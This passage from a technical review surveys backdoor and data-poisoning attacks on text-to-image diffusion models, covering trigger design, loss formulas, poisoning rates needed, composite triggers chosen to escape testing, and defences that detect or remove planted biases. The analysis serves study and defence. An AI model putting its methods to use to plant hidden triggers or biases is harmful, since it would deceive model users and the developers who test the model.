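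The success rates for objects and styles are less certain than their decimals suggest. Zhai and colleagues trained an image classifier for each kind of target to decide whether an attack had worked. The object classifiers were a little over 90% accurate, so the true rates could be several points higher or lower. These classifiers were also trained only on pictures containing one object or the other, so one that separates dogs from cats must answer "dog" or "cat" even when the picture shows an umbrella and neither animal. The paper gives no success rate for the clean model. This matters little for cats, because a prompt for a dog should rarely produce one, but some ordinary prompts may well produce a black-and-white photo even without a backdoor.

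The object backdoor also worked on a word that was not used to train it. With the trigger, a prompt for a puppy produced a kitten. The network had therefore learned something about the relation between dogs and cats, not just to substitute one word for another.

### Where the trigger acts

Using the prompt "A dog runs across the field", Zhai and colleagues mapped the trigger's cross-attention weight across the picture. With the pixel backdoor, the weight concentrated on the corner where the patch appeared. With the object backdoor, it fell on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. With the style backdoor, it spread over the whole picture.

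These maps are consistent with the trigger steering the parts of the picture that need to change. But they come from only one prompt and one target of each kind, and they may not show everything the trigger does. The text encoder represents each token in context, so the trigger can also change the encoding of "dog" and affect the picture through that word.

A trigger made of common words can fire by mistake. In one experiment, the trigger was the phrase "I love diffusion" at the start of the prompt, but with simple training the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of these words. Zhai and colleagues then extended the regularization loss to cover incomplete and misplaced triggers. In their example images, the patch then appeared only when the whole phrase opened the prompt, but they don't report a false trigger rate.

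BadT2I as tested requires more access than the data poisoning named in the paper's title. The attacker has to run the training, because both the regularization loss and the guidance from the clean copy change the training procedure. Zhai and her co-authors consider a dishonest training contractor, or someone who publishes a backdoored model for others to adapt. In their test, the patch backdoor survived ordinary further training. The attacker does not need to know what prompts people will type.

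### Triggers that have to suit the sampler

A backdoor with its trigger in the prompt can leave the sampler alone. A trigger in the starting noise is harder to handle, because the sampler has to remove it on the way to the picture. BadDiffusion did this with the standard sampler and largely failed with DDIM. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, worked out why, and derived a general version of their earlier attack. Its route from the target to triggered noise is

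x′_t = α̂_t · x* + ρ̂_t · r + β̂_t · ε

where x* is the target picture and r the trigger image, as before. The three coefficients set how much of the target, the trigger image and the noise is present at step t. Different choices of coefficients cover different kinds of diffusion model, and one choice gives back BadDiffusion. In the notation of the previous section, the loss on this route is

‖ε + (2 / (1 + ζ)) · c_t · r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖²

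For random samplers, which add fresh noise at every step, ζ = 1 and the loss has the same form as BadDiffusion's. For deterministic samplers, which add none, ζ = 0 and the trigger term doubles. The doubling is needed because a deterministic sampler has no fresh noise to counteract and so applies the network's estimate at half the strength. A network trained for a random sampler would therefore remove the trigger only half as fast as it should in a deterministic one. By the same argument, a network trained with ζ = 0 would overcorrect in a random sampler, so the formula covers both families of samplers but each trained backdoor suits only one.

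(The paper describes a test with DDIM, whose randomness is adjustable, and reports that BadDiffusion failed at full randomness and worked at none. This contradicts both the derivation and BadDiffusion's earlier results, so the two settings are probably swapped.)

Chou and colleagues found that altering about 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images was enough for a successful backdoor with all seven samplers they tried. Clipping pixel values, which had disabled BadDiffusion, did little to stop this backdoor. With most deterministic samplers, clipping made ordinary pictures worse and left the backdoor working.

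VillanDiffusion also covers text-to-image models, with the trigger in the caption. In this case, its loss has two parts, one that pairs clean captions with their own pictures and one that pairs triggered captions with a single target picture. Chou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 this way on captioned pictures of celebrity faces and of Pokémon, leaving the text encoder frozen. The change is cruder than BadT2I's because a successful trigger replaces the whole picture with the target, such as one particular image of a cat, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

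More usefully, Chou and colleagues compared ten triggers by caption similarity, the cosine similarity between the encodings of a caption with and without the trigger. When this similarity was high, the model could not distinguish the two captions and produced the target about as often for clean prompts as for triggered ones. In both datasets, the invented word "mignneko" had low similarity and worked. "Anonymous" worked on the face descriptions, where its similarity was low, but did badly on the Pokémon captions, where its similarity was high.

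A frozen encoder thus limits the attacker to triggers that it already encodes distinctively, and odd strings are an easy choice. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later criticised existing attacks for relying on unnatural prompts. Caption similarity helps to explain why attackers chose such prompts.

### Personalization with the wrong pictures

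Huang and his co-authors looked for a way to plant a backdoor with fewer resources. They turned to personalization, which teaches a model a new subject from a few images. For example, someone might teach a model that "[V] dog", with [V] as a made-up word, means their own dog. Two well-known personalization techniques are Textual Inversion and DreamBooth. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary and searches for the numbers that make the model draw the subject, while the rest of the model stays frozen. DreamBooth keeps the dictionary and retrains the denoising network to connect existing tokens with the subject.

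*Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) pairs a phrase with pictures that don't match it. The model learns, for example, that "beautiful car" means a particular chow chow. Four to six pictures were enough. The attack produces a specific dog, whereas BadT2I produces any cat.

The researchers tried five subjects with the triggers "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", and generated 100 images for each combination. They also gave the backdoored models ordinary prompts such as "a photo of backpack":

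| | Clean model | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, lowest to highest | – | 99–100% | 44–100% |
| "Backpack" prompt gives a backpack | 98% | 99% | 9% |
| "Dog" prompt gives a dog | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| "Car" prompt gives a car | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| "Fridge" prompt gives a fridge | 94% | 99% | 6% |

The two techniques differ so much because they change different parts of the model. Textual Inversion leaves the denoising network unchanged, so a prompt without the new entry works as before. DreamBooth retrains the network, which has to learn to connect "[V] car" with a dog while continuing to draw cars, even though the encoding of "[V] car" still contains the meaning of "car". Huang and colleagues argue that this conflict makes the attack succeed only some of the time. The damage to backpacks and fridges shows that the attack's effects also spread well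 beyond the trigger words.

The near-perfect rate for Textual Inversion calls for caution because it comes from one short prompt template and a coarse test. A CLIP model classified each image only by whether it was closer to the trigger's class or the subject's, for example to a car or a dog. The attack's main appeal is that it produces one specific dog, but any dog would have passed. Huang and colleagues also compare their 99.3% with 69.4% for BadT2I. The lower number equals the average of BadT2I's two object rates, which came from different prompts and a different judge, so the comparison does not measure the difference between the methods.

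The attacker has to carry out the personalization and then persuade people to install the result, which can be a very small file with Textual Inversion. The trigger becomes an entry in the user's dictionary, so someone who types "beautiful car" into an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion just gets a car. A user could inspect the dictionary for new entries, but it holds tens of thousands, and Huang and his co-authors doubt that an ordinary user would know which ones to suspect.

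### Editing the weights directly

Training takes the most computation in most of these attacks. Backdoors based on fine-tuning typically need substantial time and memory, according to *STEDiff*, a later paper on making them more efficient. In 2024, Wang, Guo and colleagues avoided training in *EvilEdit* by editing the cross-attention weights directly, which takes one second according to the paper's full title.

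Such an edit is possible because cross-attention computes each word's key and value by multiplying the word's encoding, c, by the matrices W_K and W_V. Let W stand for either matrix and W′ for the edited version. To make the trigger count as the target, an attacker needs

c_trigger · W′ ≈ c_target · W, and c · W′ ≈ c · W for other words c

These conditions are linear in W′, so an attacker can use linear algebra to compute a W′ that roughly satisfies them all, without generating images or adding noise to them. Whenever a prompt contains the trigger, the rest of the network receives roughly the keys and values that the target used to produce.

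One of the paper's opening examples uses "stop sign" as the trigger and "speed limit sign" as the target, the same confusion that Gu and his co-authors produced with a yellow sticker in 2017. The other uses "beautiful cat" as the trigger and takes its target from an image instead of a phrase. Both attacks change an object, and the attacker needs a copy of the model's weights and a way to get the edited version to users.

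The same algebra limits how precise an edit can be. An edit changes any word's key or value by c · (W′ − W), so a word whose encoding is close to the trigger's will shift by a similar amount. As with caption similarity, the attacker depends on how well a frozen text encoder separates the trigger from other text.

### A shared concept that refuses some prompts

Publishers can use a backdoor to restrict how people use what they share. People share Textual Inversion entries on public websites, often as files of about 30 kilobytes, and anyone who downloads an entry for a person or place can put that subject into any scene. In *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train the entry so that it no longer produces its subject when the prompt contains certain words. In their main example, the model uses the entry to draw the Eiffel Tower in response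 to ordinary prompts, but draws a red teapot when the prompt also contains "on fire".

The publisher cannot rely on a filter or an altered model, because the user runs an unrestricted copy of Stable Diffusion. The restriction has to be inside the entry itself, written v, which is the only thing that training changes:

v* = argmin over v of [ L(subject pictures, y(v)) + λ · Σᵢ L(target picture i, y(v) + wᵢ) ]

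L is the ordinary noise-estimation loss for a set of pictures and a prompt, y(v) is a prompt that contains the entry, and wᵢ is the i-th censored word. The first term trains the entry to represent its subject. The second links each combination of the entry and a censored word to an unrelated picture.

Wu and colleagues had people inspect the images and counted a success whenever an image did not match the censored prompt. If a prompt asked for a naked person, an image of a clothed one counted as a success, even if no teapot appeared. This test is easier to pass than an attacker's, because the publisher only needs the forbidden scene to be missing. They tested four cases, with one censored word each for deception, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking content. The success rate was 99% in one case and 100% in the others, compared with 2% to 23% for entries without the backdoor. Entries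 with the backdoor drew their subjects slightly less faithfully, and the average CLIP similarity to the original pictures fell by about 0.03 to 0.04.

Censoring three words at once ("on fire", "burning" and "nazi") also had a 99% success rate. The word "fire" alone activated the backdoor for "on fire" 99.5% of the time, and the backdoor worked wherever the censored word appeared in the prompt. The researchers could not get the success rate below about 91% by tampering with the entry's numbers, and doing so also reduced the quality of the subject.

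However, the protection covers only listed words, so a synonym the publisher did not think of may go through. Long lists are difficult because an entry has little room to store information. Even with three words, the target pictures began to merge, and an alarm clock and an elephant statue came out shaped like the teapot. Censoring more words also made pictures of the protected subject less faithful, although using several vectors per entry helped. The success rate fell to 67% when Wu and his co-authors used pictures of the protected subject itself as the target.

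The publisher needs the original pictures and has to train the entry from the start, so a website cannot use this method to add censorship to a finished upload. Wu and colleagues also assume that the user cannot train a new entry, but anyone with a few photographs of the subject and the skill to use them can make one without restrictions. Users don't need an entry for the Eiffel Tower at all, because Stable Diffusion can already generate it from its name. The method is most useful for subjects that the base model cannot already generate and that few people have pictures of.

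### The methods compared

| Method | Part of the model altered | Trigger | Content changed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Denoising network | Invisible character, rare token or phrase in the prompt | A patch, one object, or the style | Control of training |
| VillanDiffusion, noise trigger | Denoising network | Pattern in the starting noise | Whole picture, replaced by a fixed image | Control of training, and of the starting noise when the backdoor is used |
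| VillanDiffusion, caption trigger | Denoising network | Distinctive word or symbol in the prompt | Whole picture, replaced by a fixed image | Control of training |
| Personalization by Textual Inversion | Dictionary of the text encoder | New entry, which can look like an ordinary phrase | One object, replaced by a specific subject | A few pictures, and a user who installs the entry |
| Personalization by DreamBooth | Denoising network | Phrase made of existing tokens | One object, replaced by a specific subject, with damage to ordinary prompts | A few pictures, control of fine-tuning, and a user who installs the model |
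| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights | Word or phrase | One object, named or shown by the attacker | A copy of the weights, and a user who installs the edited model |
| Concept censorship | A shared Textual Inversion entry | Censored word used together with the entry | Forbidden scene, replaced by an unrelated picture | The publisher's own pictures and control of the entry's training |

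## Poisoned training images, 2023 to 2024

Most of the attackers described so far run the training themselves or edit the finished weights. An attacker who can only contribute captioned pictures to a training set can't add a loss term to preserve the model's behavior on ordinary prompts, as Struppek's and Zhai's teams did. The rest of the developer's training data can also dilute the effect of those pictures.

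*From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared BadT2I, which controls training, with an attack that alters only the data. Both attacks used the same 500 pictures of cats and dogs, and both aimed to replace a dog with a cat and add a patch to the picture. With half the data altered, BadT2I produced the patch and the wrong animal in 58.4% of images, and the data-only attack did so in 53.2%. With a tenth altered, the rates were 11.6% and 8.4%. FID was about two points worse for the data-only attack. Control over training therefore made little difference in this test, but the attacker still supplied a large share of the data, which an outsider can't do when a developer collects hundreds of millions of images from the web.

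### Few pictures for each word

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue that the size of the whole training collection matters less than it seems, because poisoned images for one word compete mainly with the clean images for that word and closely related words. Those clean images are a tiny part of the collection, which they call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images that developers often use for training, only about 0.1% of the images go with the word "dog" and 0.04% with "fantasy". More than 92% of the nouns in the captions go with fewer than 240,000 images each.

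The first attack used plain mislabelling, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. The model was trained from scratch on a million captioned images, including an average of 2,260 clean images related to each attacked concept. With 500 mislabelled pictures, the model drew the wrong thing 77% of the time, and with 1,000 it did so 92% of the time. But mislabelled pictures are easy to find. A standard check of whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of them, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean data.

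Nightshade's poisoned pictures look like dogs to people and have captions about dogs, but they resemble cats to an image generator in training. They also have more influence than ordinary pictures because they all push the network's weights in a similar direction, while clean photographs of dogs vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

### How many pictures Nightshade needs

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on the model trained from scratch and on three pretrained models: Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd IF. They updated each pretrained model with 100,000 clean images plus the poisoned ones. About 50 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. The attack also worked with more elaborate prompts, such as those for a dog in the Amazon rainforest or a dog in the style of Van Gogh.

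These rates are easier to achieve than most attack success rates, because an image counted as a success if a CLIP classifier assigned it to any concept other than the requested one. A badly drawn dog could therefore count even if no cat appeared. Clean models scored up to 8%. Shan and colleagues also asked 185 people how well the prompt described each image, which again measures failure to draw a dog. The evidence that cats replace the dogs comes mainly from example pictures.

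A few poisoned pictures are enough partly because the update is small. If 0.1% of images are associated with "dog", 100,000 new images include only about 100 of dogs, so adding 100 poisoned pictures would make half of the new dog material poisoned. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the amount of related clean data, and averaged 2% of it. The pretrained models had already seen an average of 986,000 related images per concept. If the 2% figure held at that scale, poisoning one concept during the original training would take nearly 20,000 pictures. A large group of artists targeting the same concept might produce that many, but one artist's portfolio would be too small.

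Still, 2% is very little. A model that simply reproduced the proportions in its training data would get the poisoned word wrong only occasionally.

### Spread to related words

A developer might hope to get around the poison by rewording prompts, for example by replacing "dog" with "big puppy". This would often fail, because the damage spreads to words that the text encoder represents similarly. Shan and colleagues measured the spread in SDXL:

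| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 poisoned pictures | 300 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The percentages are success rates by the same CLIP test, so the results in the bottom row are no worse than a clean model's. The damage also reaches some prompts that share no obvious wording with the poisoned concept. When Shan and colleagues poisoned an art style with 200 pictures, prompts that named only an artist known for that style failed at least 91% of the time in all four models. Poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, but had little effect on those in Van Gogh's style.

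Poisoning many concepts at once damaged everything the model drew. With 100 poisoned pictures for each of 250 concepts, SDXL's FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6. With 500 concepts it reached 47.4, close to the 49.4 of a model that outputs random noise. Shan and colleagues attribute this to a moderate number of attacks, but 250 attacks of this size add up to 25,000 pictures. Added to the usual 100,000 clean images, that is a fifth of the data, about the share they say an attacker needs to degrade a classifier in general.

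### Nightshade as a deterrent

Shan and colleagues built Nightshade for artists and companies that don't want developers to train on their work. Websites can ask automated collectors to stay away, and some developers offer opt-out lists, but compliance is voluntary and hard for outsiders to verify. In a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *AI beware*, the team says it doesn't aim to break models, but to make training on unlicensed images more expensive so that paying for a licence becomes a reasonable alternative. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025) puts the combined total for Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool meant to prevent imitation of artists' styles, at more than 8.8 million. These figures don't measure how many poisoned images have ended up in training sets.

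In *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models*, Breen reports an objection that using Nightshade resembles illegal hacking. The comparison is strained when artists post altered pictures on their own pages, because the pictures affect a model only if a developer collects them. Nightshade may still harm people who had no part in the collecting, since everyone who uses the model gets the wrong pictures.

A more practical objection is that the protection may not last. Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, raised the possibility of an arms race between artists and developers. Shan and colleagues argued that if developers learn to detect poisoned pictures and discard them, the artists have achieved what they wanted. But according to the University of Cambridge, the method in *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) identified Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed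 the protection. A developer could then train on the restored pictures instead of discarding them. The researchers conclude, in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), that such tools offer "only a false sense of protection". Artists can't update the protection in copies that other people have already downloaded, so a developer can keep those copies until better removal tools appear.

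### Reproducing a picture the model never saw

Copyright owners could also use poisoning to create evidence against a developer. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) imagine an owner who wants to sue and needs the developer's model to reproduce a particular picture. Although the picture is not in the training data, the model learns its elements from separate poisoned images, none of which closely resembles the whole. The trigger is an ordinary prompt that describes these elements together, which leads the model to combine them.

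Wang and colleagues suspected that models which are better at combining elements would be easier to attack. They tested five versions of Stable Diffusion, with poisoned images making up 10% of the training data. The table shows how often the trigger produced a copy, averaged over 20 target pictures in each of two collections:

| Stable Diffusion version | Pokémon pictures | Midjourney pictures |
|---|---|---|
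| 1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| 1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| 1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| 1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

The rate clearly rises from version 1.1 to 1.3, but the last three versions are within three points of each other, a small difference for 20 targets. All five versions share an architecture and differ mainly in how much additional training they had. The results support a link between additional training and vulnerability within this family, but supporting the title's general claim about stronger models would require tests on models with different designs.

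The attack was much weaker when poisoned images were a small part of the data. With about 118 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, 25.2% of triggered images were copies, compared with 1.1% when the same number was mixed with 60,000 clean images, a poisoning rate of 0.2%. A backdoor that so rarely produces copies would be a poor way to reach ordinary users, but someone looking for evidence can generate hundreds of images and keep the best match.

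Wang and colleagues counted an image as a copy if a copy-detection network scored it above 0.5. To support this threshold, they cite a pair of images from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI that scored 0.47. That pair falls below the threshold, so the threshold may miss some images that a copyright owner would take to court. Even if developers keep a picture out of the training data, the model may still be able to reproduce it.

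### What classifier-style poisoning does to a generator

Pan and colleagues poisoned diffusion models using the method of *BadNets*, an attack on image classifiers that used a yellow sticker. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of ten kinds of object. They added a small black-and-white square to some of the photographs that didn't show garbage trucks and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck".

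In a classifier, the square would be the trigger. An image generator receives only the prompt, so here the trigger is the ordinary phrase "garbage truck", and the square becomes part of what the model draws. With 10% of the other photographs altered, a prompt for a garbage truck gave these results:

- 54% of images showed the wrong object with the square.
- 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the square.
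- 0.5% showed the wrong object without the square.
- 26.1% were normal.

The 19.4% is surprising because no real garbage truck in the training data had the square. The model had learned to connect the square with the caption independently of the objects that didn't match it. For prompts about other objects, its pictures scored about as well on FID as a clean model's.

Pan and colleagues use the term "amplification" for the high share of generated images that contain the square trigger. The square appeared in 73.4% of generated images, compared with a poisoning rate of 10%. A fairer baseline is the share of training images with the garbage-truck caption that contained the square, which was about 47% if the ten classes are of equal size. On a second collection, with 15 classes of 200 images each, the corresponding shares were 94% of the generated images and 58% of the training images.

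At a poisoning rate of 1%, most of the images with the square showed the correct object. At rates of about 5% and above, more of them showed the wrong object than the correct one. Pan and colleagues call this shift a phase transition.

### Whether poisoned outputs help defenders

Pan and colleagues argue that defenders can use poisoned generators to protect classifiers. If a generator draws the square more often than it appears in the training data, the poisoning may be easier to detect in its outputs. They ran three existing detectors on the training images and on the generated ones, and scored how well each detector ranked poisoned images above clean ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Scores were higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.551 to 0.803, but some gains were below 0.01. Finding the square in generated images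 shows that the training collection is poisoned, but it doesn't directly identify which images to remove.

Training classifiers on the generated images instead of the original data weakens the attack at low poisoning rates. Most generated images with the square show the correct object, so a classifier can learn to ignore the square. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate against a classifier fell from 87.1% to 0.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. At 5% poisoning, the attack still worked 55.6% of the time. Results were less consistent on the collection with 15 classes. At 1% poisoning, one attack's success rate fell to 1.3%, but another attack still succeeded 47.7% of the time, and accuracy dropped by about nine points.

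These methods could help someone who already plans to train a generator on suspect data, but training one just to clean a classifier's data is expensive. They also do little for the generator's users, who still get a square and the wrong object when they ask for a garbage truck.

### When an ordinary word is the trigger

Shan and colleagues distinguish Nightshade from backdoors because it needs no special trigger. A model with a backdoor still produces a dog for "dog" until someone adds the trigger, such as an invisible character. Once Nightshade has poisoned "dog", the model has no normal response to the word. Someone who plants a backdoor also usually wants it to go unnoticed, while Nightshade is meant as a deterrent, which works only if developers notice or expect the damage.

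The formal definition of a backdoor does not clearly exclude this kind of poisoning. Let P(y) = 1 whenever the prompt y contains "dog". The poisoned model then gives the attacker's output when P(y) = 1 and roughly normal output otherwise, as the definition requires, except that the poisoning also damages the output for related words. The definition does not require the trigger to be rare.

The rarer a trigger is, the less likely ordinary testing is to reveal the backdoor. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 random prompts that use words as often as LAION's captions do. If each prompt has a 0.1% chance of containing "dog", the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the trigger needs two unrelated words of that frequency, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Composite triggers such as "doctor" and "reading" are therefore easy to miss in testing, although related words occur together more often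 than this calculation assumes. Wang and colleagues' trigger is rarer still, because few people would describe all the main elements of one particular picture.

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Silent Branding, for example, makes a model add a logo to its pictures in response to ordinary prompts.

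## Biasing what the prompt leaves open, 2024 to 2025

The doctor backdoor is one of six that Naseh and colleagues built to change only a feature that the prompt leaves open. Users therefore don't see an obvious failure, as they would if they asked for a garbage truck and got a different object with a square on it.

*Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* was first posted in June 2024 and was published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 as *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*. According to the abstract of an October 2024 version, the attack makes the biases four to eight times as common. The published abstract omits this claim, and the detailed results in the October version support it for only four of the six biases.

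### Triggers made of two ordinary words

Each trigger combines a noun with a verb or an adjective, such as "president" with "writing". The backdoor should activate only when a prompt contains both words, so testers who try one word at a time should miss it.

The attack poisons the training data and uses the ordinary training loss. Each poisoned picture shows the target, but its caption contains only the two trigger words and leaves the target out. For instance, a picture shows a bald president in a red tie, while its caption mentions only a president writing. Because the caption doesn't mention the bald head or the tie, the network learns to associate them with the trigger words. It might then draw bald men for "president" alone, so the training data also include ordinary pictures whose captions contain only one of the trigger words. When Naseh and colleagues added more of these, fewer prompts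 with only one trigger word produced the target.

The published version estimates that an attack costs $10 to $15. A similar estimate in the 2024 version covered only producing the altered examples, so training is an additional cost.

The two words in each trigger are common but rarely appear together. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, Naseh and colleagues found 1,873 captions with "Chinese" and "eating", 791 with "doctor" and "reading", and seven with "professor" and "cinematic". They also searched two large collections of prompts that people had given to image generators, but found so few with both trigger words that they had GPT-4 write all the test prompts. Ordinary users can set off these backdoors by accident, as the paper claims, but would rarely do so with these pairs.

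### Six biases, measured with and without the backdoor

The other five backdoors went through the same test as the doctor backdoor, with 100 short, 100 medium and 100 long prompts and 6,000 images for each rate. Of the six backdoors, the first three are in SDXL and the last three are in Stable Diffusion 2.

| Trigger words | Target | Clean model | Backdoored model | Increase in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
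| president, writing | Bald president in a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 52.6 | 5.4 |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 24.9 | 1.6 |
| professor, cinematic | Female professor | 8.6% | 68.5% | 59.9 | 8.0 |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 36.7 | 3.7 |
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% | 62.6 | 4.4 |
| Einstein, writing | Einstein in a top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 40.5 | 6.9 |

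All six attacks raised the bias rate substantially, but the ratios depend heavily on how often the clean model already showed the target. An old person appeared in 43.9% of the clean model's images, so even a perfect attack could have raised that rate only 2.3-fold. Dividing each increase by the share of clean images that lacked the target shows how much of the maximum possible increase the attack achieved. By that measure, the age attack reached 44%, about the same as the top hat (43%) and yellow wall (42%) attacks, while the doctor attack reached 77%.

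As with the doctor, the rates were higher in the test with one fixed prompt. The president was bald and wore a red tie in 88.6% of images, and Einstein had a top hat in 74.3%. Longer and more varied prompts contain other details that may compete with the target. Naseh and colleagues call the varied test a "real-world" evaluation, but a language model wrote its prompts, so people's own prompts could give different rates.

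The vision-language model LLaVA judged the images by answering simple questions. For the doctor attack, the question was "Do you see a dark-skinned person?", so an image with a light-skinned doctor and a dark-skinned patient would wrongly count. Such mistakes affect both image models, so they distort the increase less than the rates themselves. Naseh and colleagues compared LLaVA with human judges only for skin colour and the top hat, not for age, sex, baldness or the yellow wall. Whether someone "looks old" is probably harder to agree on than whether there is a top hat.

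### When only one of the words appears

The backdoored models should behave normally when a prompt contains only one trigger word. In some cases they came close, and in others they did not:

| Target | First word alone | Clean | Backdoored | Second word alone | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald president in a red tie | president | 8.5% | 18.6% | writing | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Old person | Chinese | 32.1% | 42.6% | eating | 23.1% | 29.8% |
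| Female professor | professor | 14.7% | 59.7% | cinematic | 15.8% | 37.9% |
| Yellow wall | president | 19.4% | 20.4% | writing | 20.4% | 22.9% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | doctor | 16.6% | 33.9% | reading | 9.8% | 31.1% |
| Einstein in a top hat | Einstein | 7.8% | 13.4% | writing | 5.4% | 6.4% |

"Professor" alone produced a woman in 59.7% of images, compared with 68.5% for both words, so in practice a single, fairly common word triggers this backdoor. With the yellow wall, by contrast, neither word alone raised the rate by more than 2.5 points, so a model can learn to respond to the combination. Naseh and colleagues list the leakage as a limitation but say it is not critical in most cases. They leave open which kinds of words make it worse.

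Leakage makes a backdoor much easier to find. A tester with a list of 1,000 nouns and another of 1,000 verbs and adjectives would have a million pairs to check, but only 2,000 single words. Testing the single words would probably reveal the professor backdoor and might reveal the doctor one, where each word alone at least doubled the rate. It would almost certainly miss the yellow wall backdoor.

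For prompts with neither trigger word, the backdoored and clean models were within two points of each other in all six cases.

### Diluting the poisoned pictures

To simulate an outsider who posts pictures on the web, Naseh and colleagues mixed 400 altered pictures into fine-tuning sets of up to 200,000 images. In the largest set, the altered pictures made up 0.2% of the data, but the bias rate was still significantly higher than the clean model's. Wang and colleagues' copying attack had almost stopped working at the same poisoning rate.

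Concept sparsity probably helps here even more than it helps Nightshade, because few pictures have captions with both words. If the other 200,000 images were typical of LAION-400M, on average fewer than one of them would have a caption with both "doctor" and "reading". The added data would reduce the poisoned share of the training set but contain almost nothing to contradict the poison. Pictures of doctors in general would still counteract it to some extent, since the model has to learn that the feature goes with the pair of words.

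The result is weaker evidence about models trained from scratch, because the attack fine-tuned a finished model and 0.2% of a collection as large as LAION-400M would be 800,000 pictures. Fewer might be enough if only the competing pictures matter, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Naseh and colleagues also trained two backdoored models further on 5,000 to 50,000 clean pictures. The bias rate fell as the number of clean pictures grew, but it remained above the clean model's rate even with 50,000. One would expect this if the clean pictures rarely contained the trigger pair.

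### Does a high CLIPScore make an attack undetectable?

In all six cases, the CLIPScore for prompts with both trigger words differed by at most 0.1 between the clean and backdoored models. Naseh and colleagues treat this as evidence that the attack is hard to detect. They argue that users mainly care whether the picture contains what they asked for, and tend to overlook everything else if it does.

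Concluding that users will not notice the bias because the images match their prompts well requires an assumption about users that the researchers did not test. Even if users notice nothing, a person who checks models for hidden biases might, because they would compare many images, while CLIPScore grades each image on its own.

In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) planted 17 biases in Stable Diffusion 2 using the method of Naseh and colleagues, then tried to remove them. According to one of their automatic judges, removal reduced the average bias rate from 90.1% to 20.4%, but the average CLIP score barely changed, going from 0.3228 to 0.3220. A good CLIP score therefore can't show that other tests would miss the bias.

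Counting images works much better if the tester knows what to look for. For the doctor backdoor, five images are enough under the same assumptions as the earlier ten-picture calculation. A test that flags a model when at least three of the five images show dark-skinned doctors would flag the backdoored model about 95% of the time and the clean model less than 5% of the time. The age bias is harder to detect because old people are already common in the clean model's images, so a test with similar error rates would need about 40 images.

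Cai and colleagues also tried to find biases without naming them in advance. Their method shows a vision-language model several images from the same prompt and has it identify features that appear more often than the prompt explains. It identified the planted bias 68.1% of the time with three images and 91.6% with ten. OpenBias, an earlier tool for finding biases in image generators, averaged 31.1%, but the comparison reports its scores for only two of the five categories. Cai and colleagues also say that Naseh's team found OpenBias unreliable on the team's own backdoors.

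The 91.6% comes from favourable conditions. According to the supplement to the conference version, *AutoDebias* (2026), the prompts already contained the trigger words, and the detector's instructions included the claim that the images "must contain biases". The test covered five of the 17 biases, and human annotators had first selected images that showed only the target. The method therefore identifies a bias well once someone has found the right prompt. The test does not measure how often the detector would report bias in a clean model, although the supplement reports that lowering the alarm threshold made it flag harmless features too.

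Naseh and colleagues also tried to detect the backdoors, under the similar assumption that the defender knows the trigger words. They sorted the models' internal encodings of images into two clusters. Prompts with both triggers fell mostly into one cluster in the backdoored models and were spread more evenly in the clean ones. However, the figures are hard to interpret. For the top hat, the shares of prompts in the two clusters should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 71% for the backdoored model and 77% for the clean one.

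All these tests start from a prompt the defender already suspects. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to test the million word pairs described above, which would take five million images at five per pair. The size of this search is a better reason to call the attack hard to detect than its CLIPScore is.

### A bias with no fixed appearance

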